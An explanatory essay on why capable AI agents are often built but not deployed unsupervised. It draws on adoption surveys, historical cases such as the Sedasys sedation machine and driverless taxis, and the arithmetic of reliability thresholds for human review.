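# Why capable AI agents might be built but not deployed widely

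## What it means for an agent to be built but not widely deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with limited human direction, using ordinary software tools such as a web browser, a customer database, a payment system or a program that runs code. When a customer complains about a late parcel, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent can look up the order, check with the courier, decide that the customer should get a refund, and pay it. Most agents on sale in 2026 consist of a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text) inside a program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results to the model until the task ends.

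A retailer may own an agent capable of handling refunds and still not let it pay them. Capability means what a system can do in at least some attempts, which is how benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) usually measure it. Deployment means putting a system to real work. The developer, the company that makes the model, can deploy it internally, offer it to chosen outsiders, or release it to the public. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent built on the model to work, in this case the retailer.

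### From invention to diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, splits the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. In the retailer's case, the invention is a language model that can operate tools, the innovation is a customer-service agent sold under contract, and adoption happens when the retailer switches it on. Diffusion is the spread of such agents through retailing over the following years, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change laws. A developer can also use a model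 internally before any product exists.

On this account, adoption means use, not availability, and the amount of use matters as much as the number of users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that total use came to 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

The essay also forecasts that AI will take decades to diffuse, as electricity and computers did. That forecast is contestable, and it predates the wide use of coding agents. The stages are useful even to someone who expects the forecast to be wrong, because AI would still have to pass through them if it diffused quickly.

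### Withheld models and idle permissions

Two things can keep a capable agent from being widely deployed. The developer, or a government with power over the developer, may withhold the model, so outside organisations can't choose to use it. Or the model may be available to buy, but the organisations that could use it decline to let it act alone.

People often confuse agents that developers withhold with agents that customers are slow to adopt, and draw bad inferences as a result. Low adoption figures don't show that developers are careful about what they release, because adoption surveys cover only products that firms can get. It is also a mistake to infer from a developer's refusal to release a model that customers would have hesitated to use it. A withheld model can reach the public within a day if the developer changes its mind, whereas an agent on general sale will do most of the work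 it could do only after thousands of separate organisations change theirs. Many of them will adopt it only partly, like a hospital that lets an agent draft discharge letters but has a doctor sign each one.

Friction is any cost, rule or refusal, other than lack of capability, that delays or prevents deployment. Five kinds are common. An agent's errors can cost more than its labour saves, so that a firm does better to pay someone to check every action. The law on who must compensate the victims of an agent's mistake may be unclear, or may assign liability to a deployer that is unwilling to accept it. Insurers may decline to cover the loss. Fitting an agent into an organisation takes money and time, because someone has to connect it to old software, write down what experienced staff know but have not recorded, and rearrange jobs. Finally, a regulator, a profession or the owner of a website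 may refuse permission. The first kind overlaps with capability, since a better model makes fewer errors, but an agent that succeeds 49 times in 50 is capable in the benchmark sense, and in some jobs one failure in 50 is enough to prevent its deployment.

### How far agents had spread by late 2026

The consultancy McKinsey's yearly AI survey separates agents from other AI. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June about their organisations' use of agents, which they defined as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

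A company with a dozen departments can meet the "at least one" threshold by scaling agents in a single department. Across all respondents, 12% were scaling agents in IT, the most common area, compared with 3% in manufacturing. The sample also leans towards big business, with 36% of respondents working for organisations above the $1 billion line, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

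Genpact, which sells agent-based services, got a much higher figure than McKinsey from similar firms. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue said they had agents in production. Only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently across functions, and 9% had completed a significant change in how they operate. Wording probably explains much of the gap between Genpact's 79% and McKinsey's 40%. Genpact's research lead told Newsweek that respondents could count chatbots and copilots (assistants that make suggestions while a person works), even if these systems did no work across departments.

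Government statisticians have less reason to want high adoption figures, and they sample small firms as well as large ones, but most of their questions cover AI of any kind, not agents specifically. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI use every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers. The UK's Office for National Statistics does similar work, as do Statistics Canada (*Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada*, 2026) and Statistics Finland (*Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives instead.

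| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census Bureau data | US businesses | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% in early October 2026; 17.3% in November 2025 |
| Office for National Statistics | UK businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | About 35% in June 2026; about 12% in late 2023 |
| Statistics Canada | 9,251 Canadian businesses | AI in producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months | 19.2% in spring 2026; 6.1% in spring 2024 |
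| Statistics Finland | Finnish enterprises | AI technologies | 55% in spring 2026; 38% a year earlier |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |

AI use is rising quickly in every series with an earlier reading. Estimates within a single year range from 19% to 69%, more because of differences in measurement than differences between places. The Office for National Statistics explains that low estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular functions, while high ones reflect management's view of whether the firm uses any AI technology.

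In the American series, the estimated share of firms using AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes that September. The bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". By February 2026 the share was around 30%, and by October it was 40.7%, according to Willison's calculations from the bureau's files in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Nobody can say how much of the rise from 12% to 30% came from greater use rather than the new wording. Weighting firms by their number of employees also raises the estimate, from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

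Official figures for agents are sparse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) is based on 3,500 telephone interviews with UK businesses between February and May 2025. In that sample, 16% of businesses used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. That figure is old for this field. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that overall AI use had doubled to 32% in a government survey a year later, and agent use has very likely grown at least as fast from its tiny base. Statistics Canada has a category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28.2% of AI-using businesses ticked in 2026, but it doesn't separate agents from chatbots, the distinction that matters most here.

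### Coding agents and the revenue evidence

Despite the low official numbers, agents have moved beyond the laboratory in software development. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about two in ten organisations, and 31% of the larger ones, were scaling coding agents, which write, run and correct programs. Of the respondents, 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools. This is stronger evidence than a claim to be "scaling" agents, because it refers to a specific decision not to buy something. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged the effect of AI on real-world software engineering to be hard to measure but apparently modest, a judgment that now looks outdated.

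Customers are also spending more than pilots and demonstrations would account for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a widely used coding agent, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

Revenue reflects how much AI customers pay for, but it is a poor measure of how much they trust AI to work alone. A programmer who reads every line before accepting it can generate the same bill as a firm that lets an agent run all night and ships the result. Agents also use far more computation per request than chatbots. McKinsey's Michael Chui notes in the same survey report that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, has fallen, but the number of tokens used has risen faster. Some of the revenue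 growth therefore comes from longer tasks for existing customers. Twelvefold growth in a year shows that organisations are not ignoring agents, but we can't tell from it how many decisions they have handed over to them.

Other evidence suggests that use outside software is still limited. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues who used AI did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Among UK businesses that use AI, only 10% told the Office for National Statistics that they use it extensively. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though more of their organisations had moved beyond pilots.

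### When "deployed" means supervised

Two insurers could both report an agent in production but give it different authority. At one, the agent reads a claim and drafts a decision, which a clerk approves or rejects. At the other, the agent settles every claim below $2,000 by itself. Their answers to Genpact's question would match, as would their answers to McKinsey's. McKinsey's definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, and the first insurer's agent may well be capable of settling claims, even though the insurer hasn't authorized it to.

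Most organisations seem to resemble the first insurer. Genpact and the analyst firm HFS Research surveyed 545 senior executives in 11 industries about agents (Genpact, *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations*, 2026). Nearly 80% kept agents in supervised modes that require human approval for most actions (TechIntelPro, *Genpact & HFS Research*, 2026). According to the full report on the survey, *Autonomy requires trust in AI* (Daher, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty arises when an organisation must decide how much authority to hand over. Genpact and HFS both advise companies on this problem, so they have an interest in finding it widespread.

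Two official sources with no such interest agree with them about AI in general. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's sample of UK businesses, 84% of those using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs, and 2% reported none. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, a response rate of around 10%, and found that 66% of AI-using firms used AI only to augment tasks that people do. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

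These figures could also understate autonomous use. A clerk who approves 400 drafts a day is supervising in name only, but a manager answering a survey may count that as full human control. Staff also use AI without telling anyone. The Office for National Statistics found that 55% of workers reported using AI for work or education, compared with 35% of businesses. The department's telephone interviewers spoke to whoever oversaw technology at each firm, so they could not detect such unofficial use. Some autonomous use therefore probably goes unrecorded, though it seems unlikely that much of it involves paying claims or discharging patients.

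Measuring the lag properly would require knowing both the share of tasks that agents can do to the standard an employer needs and the share they actually do without anyone approving the result first. Benchmarks roughly estimate the first but tend to overstate it, and adoption surveys barely measure the second. The evidence supports a rough ordering for large companies in 2026. A majority had something they called an agent, perhaps a fifth used agents widely, and perhaps a fifth let them take most actions without approval. There is no way of knowing how much the last two groups overlap. Small firms were well behind large ones.

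The size of that lag is uncertain, but its cause matters more for what happens next. It could be the ordinary delay of a young technology, in which case a few more years of the growth rates above will close most of it. It could also come from the consequences of errors, the law, insurers' refusals and the other frictions, some of which a better model may do little to remove.

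## Earlier systems that worked and were little used

Older systems can help distinguish ordinary delay from a lasting barrier, because enough time has passed to compare the reasons people gave for slow adoption with what happened when a barrier disappeared.

A suspected barrier was what held use back if use would have spread with that barrier alone removed. A barrier can fail this test and still matter, because a buyer with two sufficient reasons to refuse will still refuse when either one is taken away. Nobody can rerun history, so the best evidence comes from places where the barrier never existed, or from the years after it was removed.

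### The Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys was a Johnson & Johnson machine that sedated patients for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, which are camera examinations of the large bowel and of the gullet and stomach. It used propofol, a sedative that acts and wears off quickly. The drug's US label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia who are not also carrying out the procedure. Without Sedasys, a gastroenterologist could therefore bring in an anaesthetist, or have a nurse give midazolam and an opioid, which leave patients drowsy for longer. According to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015), an anaesthetist's fees could add up to $2,000, while Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per use.

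The doctor chose an infusion rate. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then held the chosen rate. The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the safeguards. Sensors tracked blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and every few minutes the machine prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. Only a clinician could raise the dose, and the machine restricted increases for patients who were slow to respond. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and resumed at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell much further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

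The company's main trial, in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the usual midazolam and opioid. Nurses without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs in both groups. The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 without it, and they recovered in 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. For upper endoscopy the scores were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

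Most of the later trouble came from another of the trial's findings, that 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 (1.0%) in the other group. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. But the propofol label exists because deeply sedated patients may stop breathing, and a nurse may lack the skills to help them.

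An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in May 2009 to recommend approving SEDASYS with conditions, but the agency refused in February 2010 and formally denied approval that October, according to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). It objected to the episodes of deep sedation and to the lack of any clinical study showing that the company's proposed training would prepare staff to manage them. In August 2010 it also rejected a petition from gastroenterologists to relax the propofol label, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010).

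The society opposed both the petition and the machine. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's ASC Review, lists the society's objections, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The Americus Times-Recorder reported that when approval began to look certain, organised anaesthetists stopped opposing the machine outright and pressed for restrictive guidelines.

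The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for the two procedures, in healthy or mildly ill adults, and for minimal to moderate sedation. One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site, ready to respond to an emergency. BioSpace's *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial* shows that the company had wanted gastroenterologists and nurses to work without an anaesthesia professional.

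The FDA could lift the on-site rule if two follow-up studies met demanding standards. In one, planned for 866 patients, a single confirmed failure by staff to respond to an alarm could keep the rule in place. In the other, planned for 7,430, the rule would stay if anaesthesia professionals had to rescue two patients. The alarm study stopped after 51 patients, according to the registry entry for *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a study by Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary responsible for the machine.

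Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle became the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely, in September 2014. *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) describes 2,677 colonoscopies over the following year. Patients spent 31 minutes in recovery, compared with 46 for similar patients the year before. Two needed a mask to help them breathe, each for less than a minute, and none suffered lasting harm from the sedation. Five of the paper's authors had consulted for the manufacturer, and the comparison with earlier patients is weaker than a randomised one, but the results are consistent with the trial's.

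Only four hospitals in the country had the machine in May 2015. That month the company began a recall of the most serious class, because disinfecting methods not in the company's instructions had degraded the control unit's plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015). Johnson & Johnson withdrew the product in March 2016.

### What stopped Sedasys

In *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, Gapinski quotes a company spokesperson who attributed the withdrawal to the need to favour "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities". A month earlier, the parent company had announced about 3,000 job cuts in medical devices. This restructuring probably explains the date of the withdrawal, but it can't explain the lack of orders, since a machine in high demand would have been one of the high-growth opportunities.

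Resistance from anaesthetists, which is often blamed for the machine's limited use, could be overcome inside hospitals. A hospital executive in Toledo, Ohio, installed the machine despite staff objections. The profession had more influence earlier, when regulators were deciding the terms of use. But that influence is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence, because the FDA could cite 12 over-sedated patients without any lobbying.

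The terms themselves discouraged use of Sedasys. It had most to offer clinics with no anaesthetist, but the on-site rule excluded them. Hospitals that qualified already had anaesthetists, though not always enough. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) blames the limit to moderate sedation for leaving both patients and clinicians dissatisfied, and adds that the machine dosed too slowly for quick upper endoscopies. The Seattle hospital's figures give that complaint some support. Among 926 upper endoscopies there, 15 patients became markedly agitated because they were under-sedated, and six needed brief help with breathing (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe*, 2019). Both rates were several times higher than for colonoscopy.

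Payment is the most persuasive explanation. The machine would have replaced a $2,000 fee with a $200 one, but the clinic would have had to buy it, while the savings would have gone to the insurers and patients who paid the anaesthetist. Lin and colleagues write that endoscopy practices had "significant financial incentives" to stay with anaesthetists, and expected this to change only when insurers began paying one fixed sum for the whole procedure. Clinics did want propofol, and demand for it rose rapidly in the years when the cheapest way to deliver it had few buyers. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* reports that the share of US outpatient colonoscopies with an anaesthesia service rose from 16.7% to 58.1% between 2006 and 2015.

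Regulators in Europe and Canada approved Sedasys, a computer-assisted sedation system, in May 2010, three years before the FDA did. But Lin and colleagues state that nobody had used computer-assisted sedation in routine practice before their own programme began in 2014. If they are right, approval was not enough to bring Sedasys into routine use in Europe or Canada, although the company may not have tried hard to sell it there.

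The other comes from Seattle after the withdrawal. The hospital's staff liked the method so much that they reproduced it with ordinary programmable pumps operated by a nurse, using the same dosing and safety rules. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) reports on 3,331 patients. They recovered in 25 minutes, compared with 32 for Sedasys patients, with four cases of brief mask ventilation and no serious complications from sedation. A willing hospital could therefore get the benefit without the machine, which weakens the case that a guild blocked superior automation. Much of what Sedasys offered was legal cover for nurses to give propofol within the terms of an FDA approval, and the on-site rule made that cover expensive.

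Dropping only the rule that required an anaesthetist on site would probably have led some clinics to adopt Sedasys, but most clinics that could bill for an anaesthetist would have kept doing so. Changing only the payment system would have helped more, though just in places with an anaesthetist on site. Sedasys very likely needed both changes to be widely used.

### Eye screening with the liability question settled

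In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 patients. The software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

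Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, also took away the worry about liability that is often blamed for slow adoption of medical AI. It accepted liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, the company's founder, Tobey and Char argued that every maker of autonomous diagnostic software should do the same.

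*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 15,097 claims for AI detection of diabetic retinopathy in a large claims database from January 2018 to June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and guidelines advise most of them to have their eyes checked every year or two. Even if the database missed nine claims in ten, fewer than one in 200 Americans with diabetes would have had the AI test in that period.

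This case comes close to answering the one-barrier test. The system was permitted and its developer took on the liability, but use stayed very low. Removing the liability barrier may have been necessary for wider use, but it was not sufficient.

Money was again one of the remaining obstacles. American clinics had no dedicated billing code for the test until 2021. They also had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find a few minutes in a short appointment, while most of the gain from preventing blindness goes to patients and insurers years later. Wu and colleagues found that use was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals, which can best absorb such costs. The test does help where somebody else pays for and organises it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024)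 reports a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while 22% of those whom staff referred to an eye specialist completed an eye examination.

### Driverless taxis after the long delay

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and for most of the next decade the industry repeatedly and wrongly predicted that driverless travel was imminent. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, did not offer the general public rides with nobody at the wheel until October 2020, in Phoenix.

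Self-driving cars were delayed in Arizona mainly because they could not yet handle enough rare situations without a human ready to take over. Regulation was not the main barrier there, since the state had welcomed the cars since 2015 and required very little of their makers, yet the wait in Phoenix still lasted five years. California required more, and its rules did cause delay. Waymo was already running driverless cars in San Francisco when the state's utilities commission let it charge for such rides across the city at all hours, in August 2023.

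Waymo's service then grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. In February 2026, when it announced a $16 billion funding round, the company reported more than 400,000 a week across six US metropolitan areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. The researchers work for or with Waymo, but they used crash reports that federal rules require the company to file.

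Regulators can quickly withdraw permission to run driverless taxis. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding. Its better safety record seems to have made permission easier to get, even as Cruise lost its own. This is some reason to expect that more reliable systems will get permission more easily in fields where the public can see the failures.

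### A sepsis alarm that spread without working well

Sedasys and the eye test had good trial results but were not widely used. Epic's sepsis predictor is the reverse case. It is a model meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic supplied it within the electronic records software that many US hospitals run on. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They already had the software and the data connections, and the model had not gone through the kind of review that held up Sedasys for years.

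Epic's internal figures gave its sepsis prediction model an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a value of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the analysis, saying that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it.

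No external barrier was holding this system back, so the one-barrier test does not apply. But the case shows that a developer's own numbers can be weak evidence that a system "worked". If hospitals had hesitated to use the sepsis model in 2018, an observer who had only Epic's numbers might have listed it as a capable system that institutions were too timid to adopt. Some agents that look capable and go unused today will also be less capable than they look.

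### How far the analogies reach

This account includes Sedasys and the eye test because they stalled. Choosing cases this way will turn up barriers, but it can't show how often capable systems stall. The claims study by Wu and colleagues partly corrects for this because it covered every medical AI procedure with a billing code. Diabetic eye screening ranked second out of 16, with 15,097 claims. The FDA had by then authorised more than 500 AI devices, so low use was normal, at least in American medicine.

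AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compiled a broader collection of what it calls "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people held back from using despite strong incentives, such as vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In *Paths Untaken*, another broad collection, Maas (2022) argues that most people underestimate how common such restraint is, partly because abandoned projects leave few traces. These collections show that not everything that can be built gets used. But their cases were chosen as examples of restraint, and many involve societies or governments that refused a technology for ethical or safety reasons, which is less ordinary than a clinic deciding not to buy a machine because of billing problems.

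Timing also distorts the record, because a technology that seems to have failed may still be adopted later. In 2018, driverless taxis would have been a good example of a technology that impressed in demonstrations but was not adopted, and factory owners took decades to make good use of electric motors. Sedasys might also have looked different in 2026 if its owner had been willing to lose money for as long as Google did on driverless taxis.

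The largest difference is that a general-purpose agent can do many kinds of work, whereas Sedasys gave one drug for two procedures. When the market for Sedasys did not develop, the business failed. An agent that hospitals reject can still write software, where tests catch many mistakes before they do much harm. The revenue from that work helps pay for a better model, which the developer can offer to hospitals a year later at almost no extra cost. The barriers that stopped Sedasys are therefore much less likely to stop agents altogether, but they can still keep agents out of particular jobs for many years. The histories of earlier systems are a better guide to which jobs those will be than to whether agents as a whole will fail, especially where the buyer bears the cost and someone else gets the savings.

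## How reliable an agent must be before it works unsupervised

Among the frictions that keep a capable agent out of a job, the cost of its errors is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a retailer's agent decides refunds, and a clerk can check each decision before any money leaves. The agent gets a share p of its decisions right. A check costs r, and an error that nobody catches costs L. If the clerk checks everything and never misses an error, review costs r per decision. Without review, errors cost (1 − p)L per decision on average. Skipping review is cheaper when (1 − p)L is less than r, which rearranges to

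p > 1 − r/L.

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold. Above that success rate, letting the agent act unreviewed costs less than having a person check its work. If a check costs $5, the threshold depends on the loss as follows.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Threshold if review catches every error | Threshold if review catches half |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 90% | 80% |
| $5,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
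| $500,000 | 99.999% | 99.998% |

An agent that is right 98% of the time can issue $50 refunds unsupervised, because its mistakes cost the firm an average of $1 per refund and checking each one would cost $5. If the same agent ordered custom machine parts, where a mistake costs $5,000, the firm would lose an average of $100 per order to save the $5 check. Each time the loss from a mistake rises tenfold, the error rate the firm can accept falls tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%. This calculation counts only the firm's own losses, so a firm that can pass losses on to its customers will accept a less reliable agent.

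### When reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches only a share c of them, review saves c(1 − p)L instead of (1 − p)L, and the threshold falls to 1 − r/(cL). The last column of the table shows the threshold for a reviewer who catches half the errors. A firm with worse reviewers has more reason to let agents work unsupervised, because it loses less by skipping review.

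A lower reliability threshold doesn't make the task any safer, and the firm may do better not to use the agent at all. Suppose an uncaught error costs $500,000, the agent succeeds 99% of the time, and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors. Without review, the agent's errors cost an average of $5,000 per task. Review cuts that to $505, including $5 for the check. An experienced employee who charges $100 per task and makes one such error in 2,000 tasks costs an average of $350, which is less than the agent costs even with review.

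Review also tends to get worse as agents improve. A clerk who has found one error in the last thousand drafts will probably read the next one less carefully than a clerk who finds one in ten. A firm whose reviewers score very well in a pilot could therefore have much weaker protection against errors a year later.

Reviewing only the tasks an agent marks as uncertain can solve part of the problem, provided those tasks include nearly all of its errors. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 2,000 tasks wrong, a success rate of 95%. If it marks 200 tasks as uncertain and these include 99 of the errors, the other 1,800 contain only one. The success rate on the unmarked tasks is then 99.94%, high enough to skip their review when an error would lose $5,000, and the review bill falls by 90%.

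### Errors over many steps

Agents work in steps, and a task can fail at any of them. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, an agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 70-step task about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). To complete 70-step tasks 99.9% of the time, the agent could fail at only about one step in 70,000.

Assuming that steps fail independently usually makes long tasks look harder than they are, because many errors share a cause. An agent that misreads the customer's request at the start, for example, may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, where 1% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest go wrong at none, the average step succeeds 99% of the time, and 99% of 70-step tasks succeed too.

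Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes nine in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 70 steps about 93% of the time. An agent can recover when a program fails its tests, because it can read the error message and try again, but not after it has sent a payment, emailed a customer or erased the only copy of a file. The number of irreversible steps is therefore most important to a deployer. A firm can let an agent take 68 harmless steps alone and ask a person to approve the two that move money.

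### The capability-reliability gap

The formula uses a fixed success rate, but in practice the rate may change from day to day or with the wording of a customer's request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues set out to measure this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, released as a draft in February 2026 and revised for ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering.

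- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether its performance holds up when a tool fails, a database field has a new name or a user rephrases an instruction.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks the rules of the job and how much harm results.

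Each of these affects a different part of the threshold calculation. If an agent isn't consistent and robust, its success rate in a test is a poor guide to its success rate at work. Predictability determines whether a firm can limit review to doubtful cases. Safety affects the size of L, since an agent that fails by leaving a form blank costs less than one that fails by refunding the wrong person.

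Two agents can have the same average success rate of 90% but differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Suppose one has a 90% chance on every attempt at every task, while the other always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The first agent's pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 59%, while both measures are 90% for the second agent. A firm would much prefer the second agent, because it can learn which tasks the agent fails and give them to a person.

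Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service requests for refunds, booking changes and cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

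Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They scored consistency of outcome by doubling the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, subtracting one, and squaring the result. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, while a task it solves three times in five scores 0.04.

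Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely improved on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded instructions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

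Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. They also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their ability to tell their own successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Selective review depends on this ability. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect average calibration, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which tasks to check.

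In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan described 14 models over 18 months and gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Readers then found a mistake in the draft's formula for outcome consistency. The conference version corrects it, so its scores are the ones to use. The post also called predictability the weakest dimension across the board, while the conference version reports clear progress on calibration. The main finding held with newer models and after the correction.

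The study uses two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and a single agent program for each. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no longer the best available by December 2026. There is also a mathematical limit to how far consistency can lag behind accuracy. An agent that is right 99% of the time must score at least 0.96 on outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much between runs. The gap is therefore widest for agents of middling accuracy, and high enough accuracy will close part of it.

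### How firms keep errors cheap

Firms that already use agents seem to work on reducing L more than they wait for p to rise. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into production or pilots, and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Reliability was the main difficulty these developers reported.

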